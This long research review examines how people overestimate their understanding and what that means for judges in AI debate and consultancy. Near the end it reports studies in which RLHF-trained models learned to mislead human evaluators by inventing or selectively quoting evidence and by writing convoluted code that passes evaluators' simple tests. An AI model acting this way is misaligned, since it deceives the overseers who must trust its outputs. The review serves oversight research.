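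In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) ran four experiments to test whether people feel they understand something better when they believe others understand it. Some participants read that scientists understood a natural phenomenon that was new to the participants, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. Neither group read an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon.

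Participants seem to have responded to whether the knowledge was within reach, rather than inferring that anything scientists had explained must be fairly easy to understand. Their ratings of their own understanding did not rise when they read that scientists had an explanation and were keeping it secret, even though a secret explanation is equally good evidence that a phenomenon is understandable. Sloman and Rabb's third experiment provided further evidence against the idea that participants were making this inference, and against the possibility that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, later found the effect in China, which they chose as an example of a more collectivist society than the United States.

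The effect is small, however. *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who believed scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it at just 1.90 on average, near the bottom of the scale. An effect this small could not explain why people rate their understanding of a zipper at 4 or 5. The effect might be larger for familiar devices, since everyone assumes that somebody understands zippers, but this would be hard to test because researchers would struggle to convince a comparison group that nobody does.

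### Searching the internet

Search engines, and now AI chatbots, make other people's explanations easy to find. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants look up explanations online, then asked all participants to rate how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, though their searches could not have taught them the answers. Time's *It's like a knowledge confidence booster, study suggests* reports that ratings rose even when the searches turned up no answer. Fisher interpreted the results to mean that people confuse their own knowledge with what they can find online.

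Searching for information seems to raise people's confidence in their ability to explain, apart from what they find. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated and extended the earlier work in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation that describes nine experiments, concludes that the effect depends on the cues people encounter while they search.

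Fisher, Goddu and Keil did not test what participants could explain, so the higher self-ratings may have reflected a real rise in ability. In five experiments reported in *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo compared confidence with performance. Participants studied for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

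The evidence is weaker when people write explanations and researchers score them. Mattes and Pieschl's participants answered half of their questions with the help of the internet. Before they learned the rubric, they overestimated their scores by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing their answers, they overestimated by 0.55 and 0.25. Both differences between the internet and no-internet conditions are small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given p-values of about 0.06 and 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The participants were also judging answers they had written with the internet's help, so they may have been too confident in those answers without mistaking what they found online for their own knowledge.

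Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported a related finding, that difficult trivia questions make people think of the internet. They used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and slow down if a word's meaning distracts them. One replication failed in 2018, and a later attempt with 117 participants, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, also did not confirm the effect. These results do not contradict the finding that searching raises people's self-ratings, but they make it less certain that people habitually think of the internet when they do not know something.

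### Memory and reflection

Some people may be more prone to the illusion because they rate themselves without stopping to think. Gaviria and Corredor tried to produce such quick judgments in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Before rating their understanding of each historical event, students in the high-load group memorised two nonsense syllables and a scattered pattern of four coloured squares. They then had four seconds to rate it. The low-load group memorised three squares in a straight line and could take as long as they liked over the rating.

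If hurried, shallow thinking inflates opening ratings, the high-load group's ratings should have fallen further than the other group's after explaining. They fell an estimated 0.35 points further, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, students who made more errors on the memory tasks tended to have a larger illusion. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.26 in size, so memory performance accounted for about 5% to 7% of the variation in the illusion between students.

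Gaviria and Corredor suggest that a heavy memory load impaired students' memory performance, which led to a larger illusion. They had not planned the analysis behind this claim, and its statistical model fits the data poorly by the usual standards. Their measure of memory performance also included questions that checked whether students were paying attention. Students who did not take the experiment seriously could have done badly on those questions and also given careless ratings. The study therefore gives some reason to think people differ in how prone they are to the illusion, but little evidence that a heavy memory load causes it.

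The evidence about reflection is somewhat better. Psychologists often measure reflection with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people first think the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. In Gaviria and Corredor's study, students who did better on such problems had a smaller illusion. Philip Fernbach and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with consumer products. In the 2024 experiments on mechanistic framing, students with better scores rated themselves lower when they saw pictures of devices, but not when they answered true-or-false questions. Those experiments did not test what students knew about the devices, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

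### Reading a debate transcript

None of these experiments involved debates, so applying them to judges requires some guesswork. Level confusion seems the most likely to carry over. An argument's conclusion roughly corresponds to a device's function. A judge can usually tell that a step is meant to help Alice, and might mistake this for knowing why the step follows. Technical terms add to the danger. In the dispute about functors, a judge who has read "left adjoint" a dozen times may start to find the phrase familiar without knowing what a left adjoint is.

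The visible steps of an argument are less of a problem than the visible parts of a bicycle, because a judge can reread the transcript before deciding, whereas someone explaining a bicycle from memory can no longer look at it. A judge would still go wrong if the debaters never stated why one step supports the next and the judge assumed the connection was obvious. Unfamiliar steps could make judges more cautious, much as the pictures of exposed parts lowered students' ratings, but debaters who want to win have a reason to make weak steps look familiar.

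Judges can give a verdict without explaining anything, and when debate is used to supervise a system on questions that nobody can check, they may never find out that they misunderstood. The opposing debater, Bob, can partly correct for this. If Bob points out a gap in an argument that had seemed complete, the judge learns that they stopped thinking about it too soon. The judge gets no such warning if Bob misses the gap, or in a consultancy, where there is no opposing debater.

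Reading apparent experts could also make judges feel that they understand the subject, especially since the experts' explanations are there to read. The effect should be stronger in consultancy than in debate, where the experts contradict each other and judges have less reason to feel that they share in what either of them knows. Debate judges may feel too sure about the points on which both debaters agree, such as the claim that left adjoints are unique. Reading a transcript probably inflates confidence less than searching for the same material, but judges who can question the debaters, as in Michael and colleagues' study, are doing something closer to searching.

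A long debate would also strain a judge's memory, but Gaviria and Corredor's results give little reason to expect that this strain alone would make the judge feel more knowledgeable. A judge who has forgotten the opening speeches might just as easily notice that they can no longer follow the debate.

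## From devices to arguments: how well people judge their grasp of what they read and hear

A debate judge receives an argument and only has to follow it and notice where it fails, whereas the device experiments asked people to explain things like locks from memory. People might be poor at estimating what they can explain but still notice when something they are reading stops making sense. Experiments with devices can't settle whether that is true, but psychologists have also studied how well people judge their own arguments and their grasp of what they read, watch or hear in court.

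### Justifying an opinion

Fisher and Keil, in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, replaced devices with controversial topics. Participants first practised grading arguments on a seven-point scale. The analysis included only those who graded accurately enough, 95 of the 118 people in the first study. Participants then rated how well they could justify their own positions on 20 topics, including global warming and capital punishment, spending about six seconds on each. Next, they wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again. The average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

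Even the lower ratings may have been too high. Twenty-seven other people graded 36 arguments and gave them 3.31 on average, while the writers had given the same arguments 4.03. But the graders had no special expertise, and some presumably disagreed with the arguments, which tends to lower people's marks. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate short, mostly fallacious arguments only on how well justified they were. The more people favoured legalising cannabis, the higher they rated bad arguments for it (a correlation of 0.38) and the lower they rated bad arguments against it (−0.60).

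People who cared more about the topics also thought they could justify their positions better. In Fisher and Keil's first study, caring correlated at 0.45 with the opening ratings and at 0.38 with the ratings after writing. Its correlation with the graders' marks was only 0.12, which could easily be chance. Fisher and Keil conclude that caring raises people's opinion of their arguments without improving the arguments. But with only 36 arguments, the true correlation with quality could plausibly be as high as 0.4, so people who care may still argue somewhat better.

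Fisher and Keil repeated the procedure with several changes, and ratings fell every time:

| What participants had to justify | Rating before | Rating after | Correlation of caring with first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 4.40 | 3.72 | 0.45 |
| Own position, to an audience of other online participants | 4.08 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| A list of pros and cons instead of an argument | 3.78 | 2.86 | 0.42 |
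| Own position, after an exercise favouring intuition | 4.12 | 3.64 | 0.48 |
| Own position, after an exercise favouring careful thought | 4.36 | 3.76 | 0.63 |
| The opposing position | 3.78 | 3.06 | 0.15 |
| Own position, after arguing for the opposing one | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.16 |

Listing pros and cons did not weaken the link between how much participants cared about a topic and how highly they rated themselves on it, but writing a full argument for the other side did. The evidence for this is strongest for the opening ratings, though even there the change was significant only on a one-tailed test when participants argued for the other side before their own. Considering the other side did not prevent the fall in ratings, so it reduced the bias towards topics participants cared about but not the general overestimate.

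People also overestimated how well they could argue for positions they rejected, so loyalty to an opinion cannot be the whole cause. This makes the finding a little more relevant to debate judges, who usually have no stake in the answer. But all these participants were rating arguments they had to produce themselves. Someone explaining why capital punishment deters crime has to supply each step, whereas a judge reads the steps a debater has written. The judge might overestimate their understanding less, or might make a different mistake, such as accepting a step just because the debater stated it.

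Earlier work by Philip Fernbach and colleagues also makes it harder to generalise about arguments. In their experiments, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a policy after explaining how it would work, but not after listing reasons for their position on it. Fisher and Keil suggest that the topics made the difference, because a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions has a mechanism and the morality of abortion does not. Another possible reason is that the two teams asked participants to rate different things. Someone who runs out of reasons for supporting a policy has not necessarily learned how well they understand it, which is what Fernbach's participants rated.

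### Contradictions on the page

Research on reading is closer to a judge's task because readers have to follow an argument that someone else wrote. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students three short texts each and told them to search for contradictions. In two of the three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. For example, the second-to-last sentence of a text about the media and politics offered an explanation for "erratic changes" in voters' opinions, and in the contradictory version the last sentence explained the "stability" of those opinions. Students could reread as much as they liked, and then rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

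Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction and still gave a rating of 3 or 4. This happened in 6% to 51% of cases, depending on the version. It was more common when two introductory paragraphs came before the critical one, and when the grammar of the last sentence presented the contradictory claim as new information. A phrase such as "this stability" refers to something earlier in the text, but a reader who looks for it finds only erratic changes. If the sentence instead ends by saying that people's disaffection is "thus stabilizing political opinions", a reader can add the claim to what they already know without checking it against anything.

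The students' ratings were a poor guide to whether they had found the contradiction. The published counts show that they gave a high rating (3 or 4) in 97 of the 122 cases where they found it (80%) and in 45 of the 66 cases where they missed it (68%). The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because a student who spots a contradiction might reasonably say that the text is hard to understand.

The researchers explain this with what they call a default assumption. Readers assume that they understand, without continually checking, until they hit a problem such as an unfamiliar technical term. If this is right, debate judges have some protection against jargon, since they can at least tell from a word like "functor" that they may be lost. They lose that warning when a debater puts a bad inference into plain, familiar words. The effect of introductory paragraphs is also a concern for long debates,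 although Glenberg and colleagues thought it might disappear, or even reverse, if readers expected an essay exam and tried harder to see how the whole text fitted together.

*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) found that many readers who had missed a contradiction later recalled only one of the conflicting statements, or neither, and that others explained the conflict away. The paper attributes this to readers trusting too strongly in their prior beliefs or in the overall interpretation they had already formed. A judge who has decided after two speeches that Alice is right could likewise miss or explain away a contradiction in her third.

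The option to reread helps only readers who think they need it. Andy Matuschak's notes on reading research describe a 1990 study in which students answered a question about a passage and could look back if they doubted their answer. They usually used this option well for questions about a detail, but they rarely looked back for questions about the passage's theme, even when they were wrong. Students who did look back after a wrong answer corrected it only half the time. A transcript is therefore likely to help a judge more with checking what a debater said than with deciding whether the argument as a whole holds together.

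### Metacomprehension accuracy

Metacomprehension accuracy is how closely readers' judgments of their own comprehension match their test scores. In the usual experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and take the tests. Researchers then correlate each reader's predictions with their scores and average the correlations across readers. An average of 1 would mean that readers knew exactly which texts they had understood better, and 0 would mean that their predictions did not show which texts those were.

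Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) combined 94 studies in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* and found an average correlation of 0.24. In a later meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) gives a similar typical figure, 0.25 to 0.27.

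One common version of this correlation, called gamma, is easy to translate into everyday terms. The researcher takes every pair of texts that a reader ranked differently and checks whether the test scores come out in the same order, leaving out ties:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (pairs in the same order + pairs in the opposite order)

A gamma of 0.24 means that readers' judgments and their test scores put two texts in the same order in 62% of pairs and in the opposite order in 38%. Random guesses would be right in 50%. Some studies use a different correlation, so the 62% is only a rough translation of the average, but it shows that readers' judgments are a weak guide to which of two texts they understood better. The correlation is low partly because a test with only a few questions measures comprehension imprecisely, which lowers the correlation even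 for readers who judge themselves well.

The correlation does not show whether readers are overconfident. Someone who predicts scores of 5, 4 and 3 and gets 3, 2 and 1 has a perfect correlation but overestimates every score by two points. Researchers therefore also measure the average difference between predicted and actual scores, which is the counterpart of verdict calibration.

Readers seem to judge their understanding poorly because they rely on the wrong signs. They may go by how familiar or interesting a topic is, or by how many details they can recall, rather than by whether they could draw a new conclusion from the text. Their judgments improve when they expect questions that require such inferences, or when they write a summary some time after reading.

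People also find it harder to judge which texts they understood better when the texts cover similar subjects. In *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring*, Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues (2024) had 160 students read six excerpts from a psychology textbook and predict how many of five inference questions they would answer correctly on each. One group read excerpts from different areas of psychology, and their predictions were about as accurate as usual. The other group read only excerpts on social psychology and related methods, and the average correlation between their predictions and their scores was too close to zero to rule out chance. The two groups did equally well on the tests, and about two thirds of each group were overconfident.

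This result suggests that judges may have trouble telling which step of a debate they have failed to follow. All the speeches in a debate concern the same question and use the same terms, so they overlap at least as much as six excerpts about social psychology. A judge might correctly sense that they understood most of a debate but not know which part they missed, and that part could be the one inference on which the debaters disagree.

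### When confidence follows knowledge

Some readers judge their overall progress quite well. Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, ran three experiments with a text of about 1,100 words on natural selection, a topic that many people know of but misunderstand. Readers' confidence in their understanding rose in line with what they had learned. Warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence. Their confidence matched their knowledge better when they took a test before reading and learned how they had done.

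These findings are compatible with a correlation of 0.24 because Withall and colleagues tested whether people's confidence about one topic was at the right level, while most metacomprehension research tests whether readers can rank several texts by how well they understood them. A person can know roughly how much they learned from a textbook without knowing which chapter they misread. The natural selection text was also accurate and came from a textbook for beginners, so readers could trust that what they took from it was probably right. A judge cannot trust a debater in that way.

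### A clear explanation of the wrong physics

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, studied what can happen when a clear explanation is wrong. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers to watch one of two videos about force. The videos had the same narrator and animations, and each lasted just over two minutes. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a constant speed with no force acting on it. The other presented a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out. Both applied their explanation to a golf ball that rolls to a halt.

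The students then rated how far they agreed with statements about the video and their own understanding, from 1 for complete agreement to 5 for complete disagreement. The averages were 1.66 for the misleading video and 1.71 for the correct one, so both groups felt they had understood, and about equally well. But on a test scored from 0 to 1, the average for correct ideas rose from 0.45 to 0.63 after the correct video and only from 0.48 to 0.50 after the misleading one. The average for misconceptions barely changed after the correct video and rose from 0.34 to 0.65 after the misleading one.

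Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to make people feel they understood more, because the idea of stored force fits everyday experience. It did not, at least on this scale. The scale also combined judgments of whether the video was scientifically correct, whether it was well explained and whether the viewer had understood it. The students had no particular reason to distrust a video that their university had shown them, and most had not taken physics in their last three years of school.

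The students who saw the misleading video did understand it in one sense, because they could use the idea of stored force to answer new questions. But they mistook understanding the explanation for understanding physics. A debate judge can make the same mistake while following the whole argument, and what-if questions about the argument would not expose it unless some of them also tested whether the premises were true. If Bob explained that the golf ball stops because of friction, the judge could compare the two explanations. But Kulgemeyer and Wittwer showed nobody both videos, so we can't tell from their experiment whether viewers would have chosen the correct explanation.

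### Hearing half the case

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, compared people who read one side of a question with people who read both. They asked 1,261 people in the United States to imagine a school whose water supply was drying up and to decide whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side.

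Readers of one side rated their information as just as adequate as readers of both sides (the control group) did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were slightly more confident that their recommendation was the best one, at 71 on a 0–100 scale compared with 65. Their recommendations depended strongly on which side they had read. In the control group, 55% favoured merging. Support was about 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against it.

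Half of the people who had seen one side then read the arguments for the other, and their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people would keep their original recommendations, and most did. But enough switched that the groups ended up favouring a merger about as often as the control group did. This is encouraging for debate, since hearing the second side corrected much of the effect of hearing only the first. The question was fictional, though, and participants had little reason to hold strong opinions about it.

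The one-sided condition resembles consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single expert, but participants did not know that anyone had withheld half the arguments. As Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, it may seem obvious that people who cannot know what they are missing will feel well informed. A judge in a consultancy knows that no opponent is present and can allow for that, although it is unclear by how much. The experiment also had no right answer and did not test comprehension, so it shows that people can feel equally well informed with half the arguments, but not that either group misunderstood what it had read.

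### Jurors and legal directions

Jurors are probably the nearest human parallel to debate judges. With no expertise in the matter, they listen to two opposing sides and then have to choose between them. Before they decide, the trial judge gives them directions on the law, such as what counts as self-defence. Researchers can ask jurors whether they understood these directions and then test whether they did.

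Cheryl Thomas did this in *Are Juries Fair?*, a 2010 study for the UK Ministry of Justice. She had 797 jurors at three English courts watch the same simulated trial and hear the same directions. More than half found the directions easy to understand, but only 31% fully understood them in the legal terms the trial judge used. So at least about a fifth of the jurors found the directions easy without fully understanding them. The standard was strict, though, and some of these jurors may have had the right idea in their own words.

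Other jurors in the study heard the directions and also received a written summary, and the share who fully understood rose to 48%. This suggests that some of the jurors' difficulty came from having to remember what they had heard. Debate judges usually have a transcript, so they start with this advantage. But about half of the jurors with a written summary still did not fully understand the directions, even though these came from a neutral official trying to be clear.

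The parallel with debate judges is only partial. Legal directions are instructions that jurors have to apply, and no one in court argues that they are false. Jurors who misunderstand them may still have followed the lawyers' arguments about what happened. Jurors also deliberate with eleven others, who might correct their mistakes, whereas a judge in a debate experiment typically decides alone.

### What two-sided arguments might change

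The reading experiments are the most direct evidence about whether people know when they have followed someone else's argument, because they involve the same basic task as judging a debate and test comprehension instead of relying on a second self-rating. Fisher and Keil's results apply to judges only by analogy, since judges do not write the arguments. The evidence from jurors also applies only by analogy, since it concerns legal directions rather than a dispute. Gehlbach and colleagues did give some people both sides, either in one article or in two read in turn, but not as an exchange between opponents.

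None of this research measured how well people think they have followed a two-sided exchange and then tested them on it. An opponent could make judges better or worse at assessing their own understanding. If readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, a rebuttal may alert them to a problem, and Glenberg's students were not given one. But a judge who reads Bob's objection may feel that they have seen the flaw for themselves, even if they could not say why it is a flaw. If Alice then replies fluently, the judge has two accounts that both seem to make sense and no warning about which one they have misunderstood.

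An experiment could separate these possibilities. Some people would read Alice's argument alone, and others would read it with Bob's rebuttal. Everyone would rate how well they understood each step, then answer what-if questions about that step. If rebuttals act as a warning, they should lower ratings mainly for the steps where people then answer the questions wrong. If they just make people more doubtful in general, ratings should fall about equally for every step, including those people understood.

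## What AI-written explanations do to the sense of understanding

In a debate between AI systems, models write both Alice's argument and Bob's rebuttal. Models write fluently about almost anything, and developers often train them to produce text that people rate highly. Their explanations might therefore raise readers' self-rated understanding more than their tested understanding. Few experiments have measured both. Most experiments have people judge whether an AI system's answer is right, which measures their understanding only indirectly.

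### Asking a chatbot how a zipper works

The experiment closest to Rozenblit and Keil's procedure comes from Aslanov and Felmer's *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (2025). They used ChatGPT to write detailed explanations in advance for four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, then gave the questions to 102 university students. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and received the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing who or what had written them, and a control group received no explanations. Students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

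Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 of a point more than among students who only read the texts and 0.90 more than in the control group. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the reading group. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate, although both groups had received identical information.

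A larger fall could mean that the chatbot raised students' first ratings, much as searching the internet seems to, or that students learned less from the chatbot and noticed this when they tried to write. The less accurate explanations suggest that the second possibility accounts for at least part of the difference. Students may have read less carefully because they had a chatbot to ask. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which most participants copied questions into a chat and accepted the output with little challenge. They were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

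The effect of reading AI-written text is less clear. The published differences imply that ratings fell by only 0.36 of a point more among the readers than in the control group, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that getting an explanation from a chatbot makes the illusion worse, but weak evidence that reading an AI-written explanation does.

Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, studied whether students understand how ChatGPT itself works. They asked 170 students to rate their understanding. Eighty then explained how ChatGPT produces its responses, and their ratings fell. The other 90 read a university's warning against submitting AI-written text, and their ratings rose, even though the warning did not explain how ChatGPT works.

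Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have thought the researchers expected a rise, or may have treated any information about ChatGPT as understanding of it. The second reason fits the level-confusion account. About 36% of the other students' explanations covered only what ChatGPT does or how to use it. A debate judge could overrate their grasp of both an argument and the system that wrote it.

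### Explanations of an AI system's decisions

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a system gave a particular output. They often judge an explanation by asking users whether they understood it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that AI-written descriptions of technical charts raised users' self-rated understanding by 0.35 on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Neither figure shows that users understood the charts better.

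*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested whether this kind of self-rating stays as high after people are examined on their understanding. The study asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers to play lenders on a crowdlending site. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the prediction. The shading used Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the facts used to make the prediction. If the average predicted risk were 20% and one borrower's were 50%, a bad credit record might account for 25 of the extra 30 points and a low income for the other five.

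These values explain one prediction at a time. A participant might conclude that a bad credit record always adds 25 points, when it might add far less for a borrower with a different income or education. Participants' self-rated understanding of the system fell after the researchers tested them on it. They had probably assumed that a few clear explanations of single cases meant they understood the whole system.

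In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied what people read into explanations. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple prediction models and asked them to judge statements about what each explanation conveyed and what it left open. For instance, an explanation might tell an applicant the smallest change that would have secured a loan, such as a larger deposit. It is easy to conclude from this that the deposit was the most important factor, although the explanation doesn't show that.

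People's confidence was fairly accurate for information the explanations contained. For information the explanations left open, people who misread them were more confident than people who recognised their limits. Participants most often over-interpreted the kinds of explanation they understood best. A later paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), proposes adding a second explanation to cover the gaps people are likely to fill wrongly, but does not yet test this with users.

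A judge could make the same mistake in the dispute about functors. Alice shows only that certain claims do not imply that the free functor is unique. A judge who becomes sure that it is not unique has understood her objection but added a conclusion she never argued for.

Explanations can also hide a system's defects. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people colour pictures, each with a question and an AI system's answer. Half the participants also saw the system's explanation. For some items, the researchers had secretly given the system a greyscale version, and they included only items that it then got wrong. In one case, the system answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had received no colour information.

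Explanations generally raised people's ratings of the system's competence, whether or not it had received the colours. Sieker and colleagues had expected explanations to help people notice when the system could not see colour. The systems were small and old by current standards, but the problem does not depend on their size. An explanation that mentions green trees looks like evidence that the model can see colour, even when the model has only produced a likely phrase.

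Models that act as judges may have a similar weakness. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assess predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. Across five tasks, an AI-written explanation did not make the judges more accurate, though the paper reports that it made them more confident. A control with placebo text suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content.

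The effect on confidence varied. In the first task, the judges estimated how far off each prediction was. With only the relevant numbers, they were right 41.7% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5. When they were also given an explanation, the figures were 39.2% and 3.92, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### Reasoning traces and false trust

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, or intermediate text, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants had finished high school and knew some science, but the problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. Most participants therefore could not check an answer by solving the problem themselves.

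Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. Participants who saw an explanation also reported whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

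| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

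People who saw the two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers and tied for the most correct judgments. This is encouraging for debate, although a single model wrote both sides and neither side could reply to the other.

Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces increase false trust, but their figures don't support this. People who saw a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but many more right ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance.

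The helpfulness ratings are better evidence about the sense of understanding. People most often said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But the second model had written those arguments independently of the first model's reasoning, so they were a poor source of information about it. Participants seem to have treated a good argument for the answer as an explanation of how the AI had reached it.

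When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided explanations, the accuracy pattern reversed, and people judged 64.0% correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they did not. Since participants sorted themselves into these groups, the figures can't show that finding an explanation helpful caused anyone's mistakes. But they suggest that people's sense of being helped is a better guide to the truth when they have seen a case against the answer.

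### Training models on human approval

The explanations in these studies came from models that had not been trained to persuade those particular readers. Debate training would push models to persuade the judge, since the judge's verdict determines their reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how such pressure affects human evaluators. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that consultancy is meant to imitate.

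Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both learned from cheaper substitutes for human ratings. The story model learned from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The researchers tried two, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators tend to write simple tests.

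Thirty-five people then judged the answers about stories, with three minutes and access to the story. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes and the chance to run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training. To measure how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

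| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Mistaken judgments overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly improved, but evaluators approved more of them. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

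The trained models misled evaluators in different ways on the two tasks. On the stories, the model invented or selectively quoted evidence, argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made subtler errors in causal reasoning. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, but these ratings are not reliable probabilities because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure. The wrong answers could well have given evaluators a false sense of understanding, much as the clear but mistaken physics video did.

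The trained model's wrong programs had fewer self-contained parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators often stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. These evaluators may have known that they did not understand the code. Training can therefore lead evaluators to mistaken verdicts even when they have no illusion of understanding, if they trust a check that the model has learned to pass.

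### The dispute over the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the setup produced much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could seldom find the right answer. The reward model was not given the stories and could only favour arguments that sounded good.

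Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

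In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team write that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. They add that many developers also have to shorten texts during training. But their original paper presented the method as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

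The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training from human feedback makes models misleading. But evaluators still accepted far more wrong answers after the training, whatever caused the models to change. The most defensible conclusion is that a model can learn to persuade people when its training rewards persuasion and gives it little chance to be right. This could happen in debate on questions that neither the judge nor the debaters can settle, though the strategy would work less well against an opponent who spots invented evidence.

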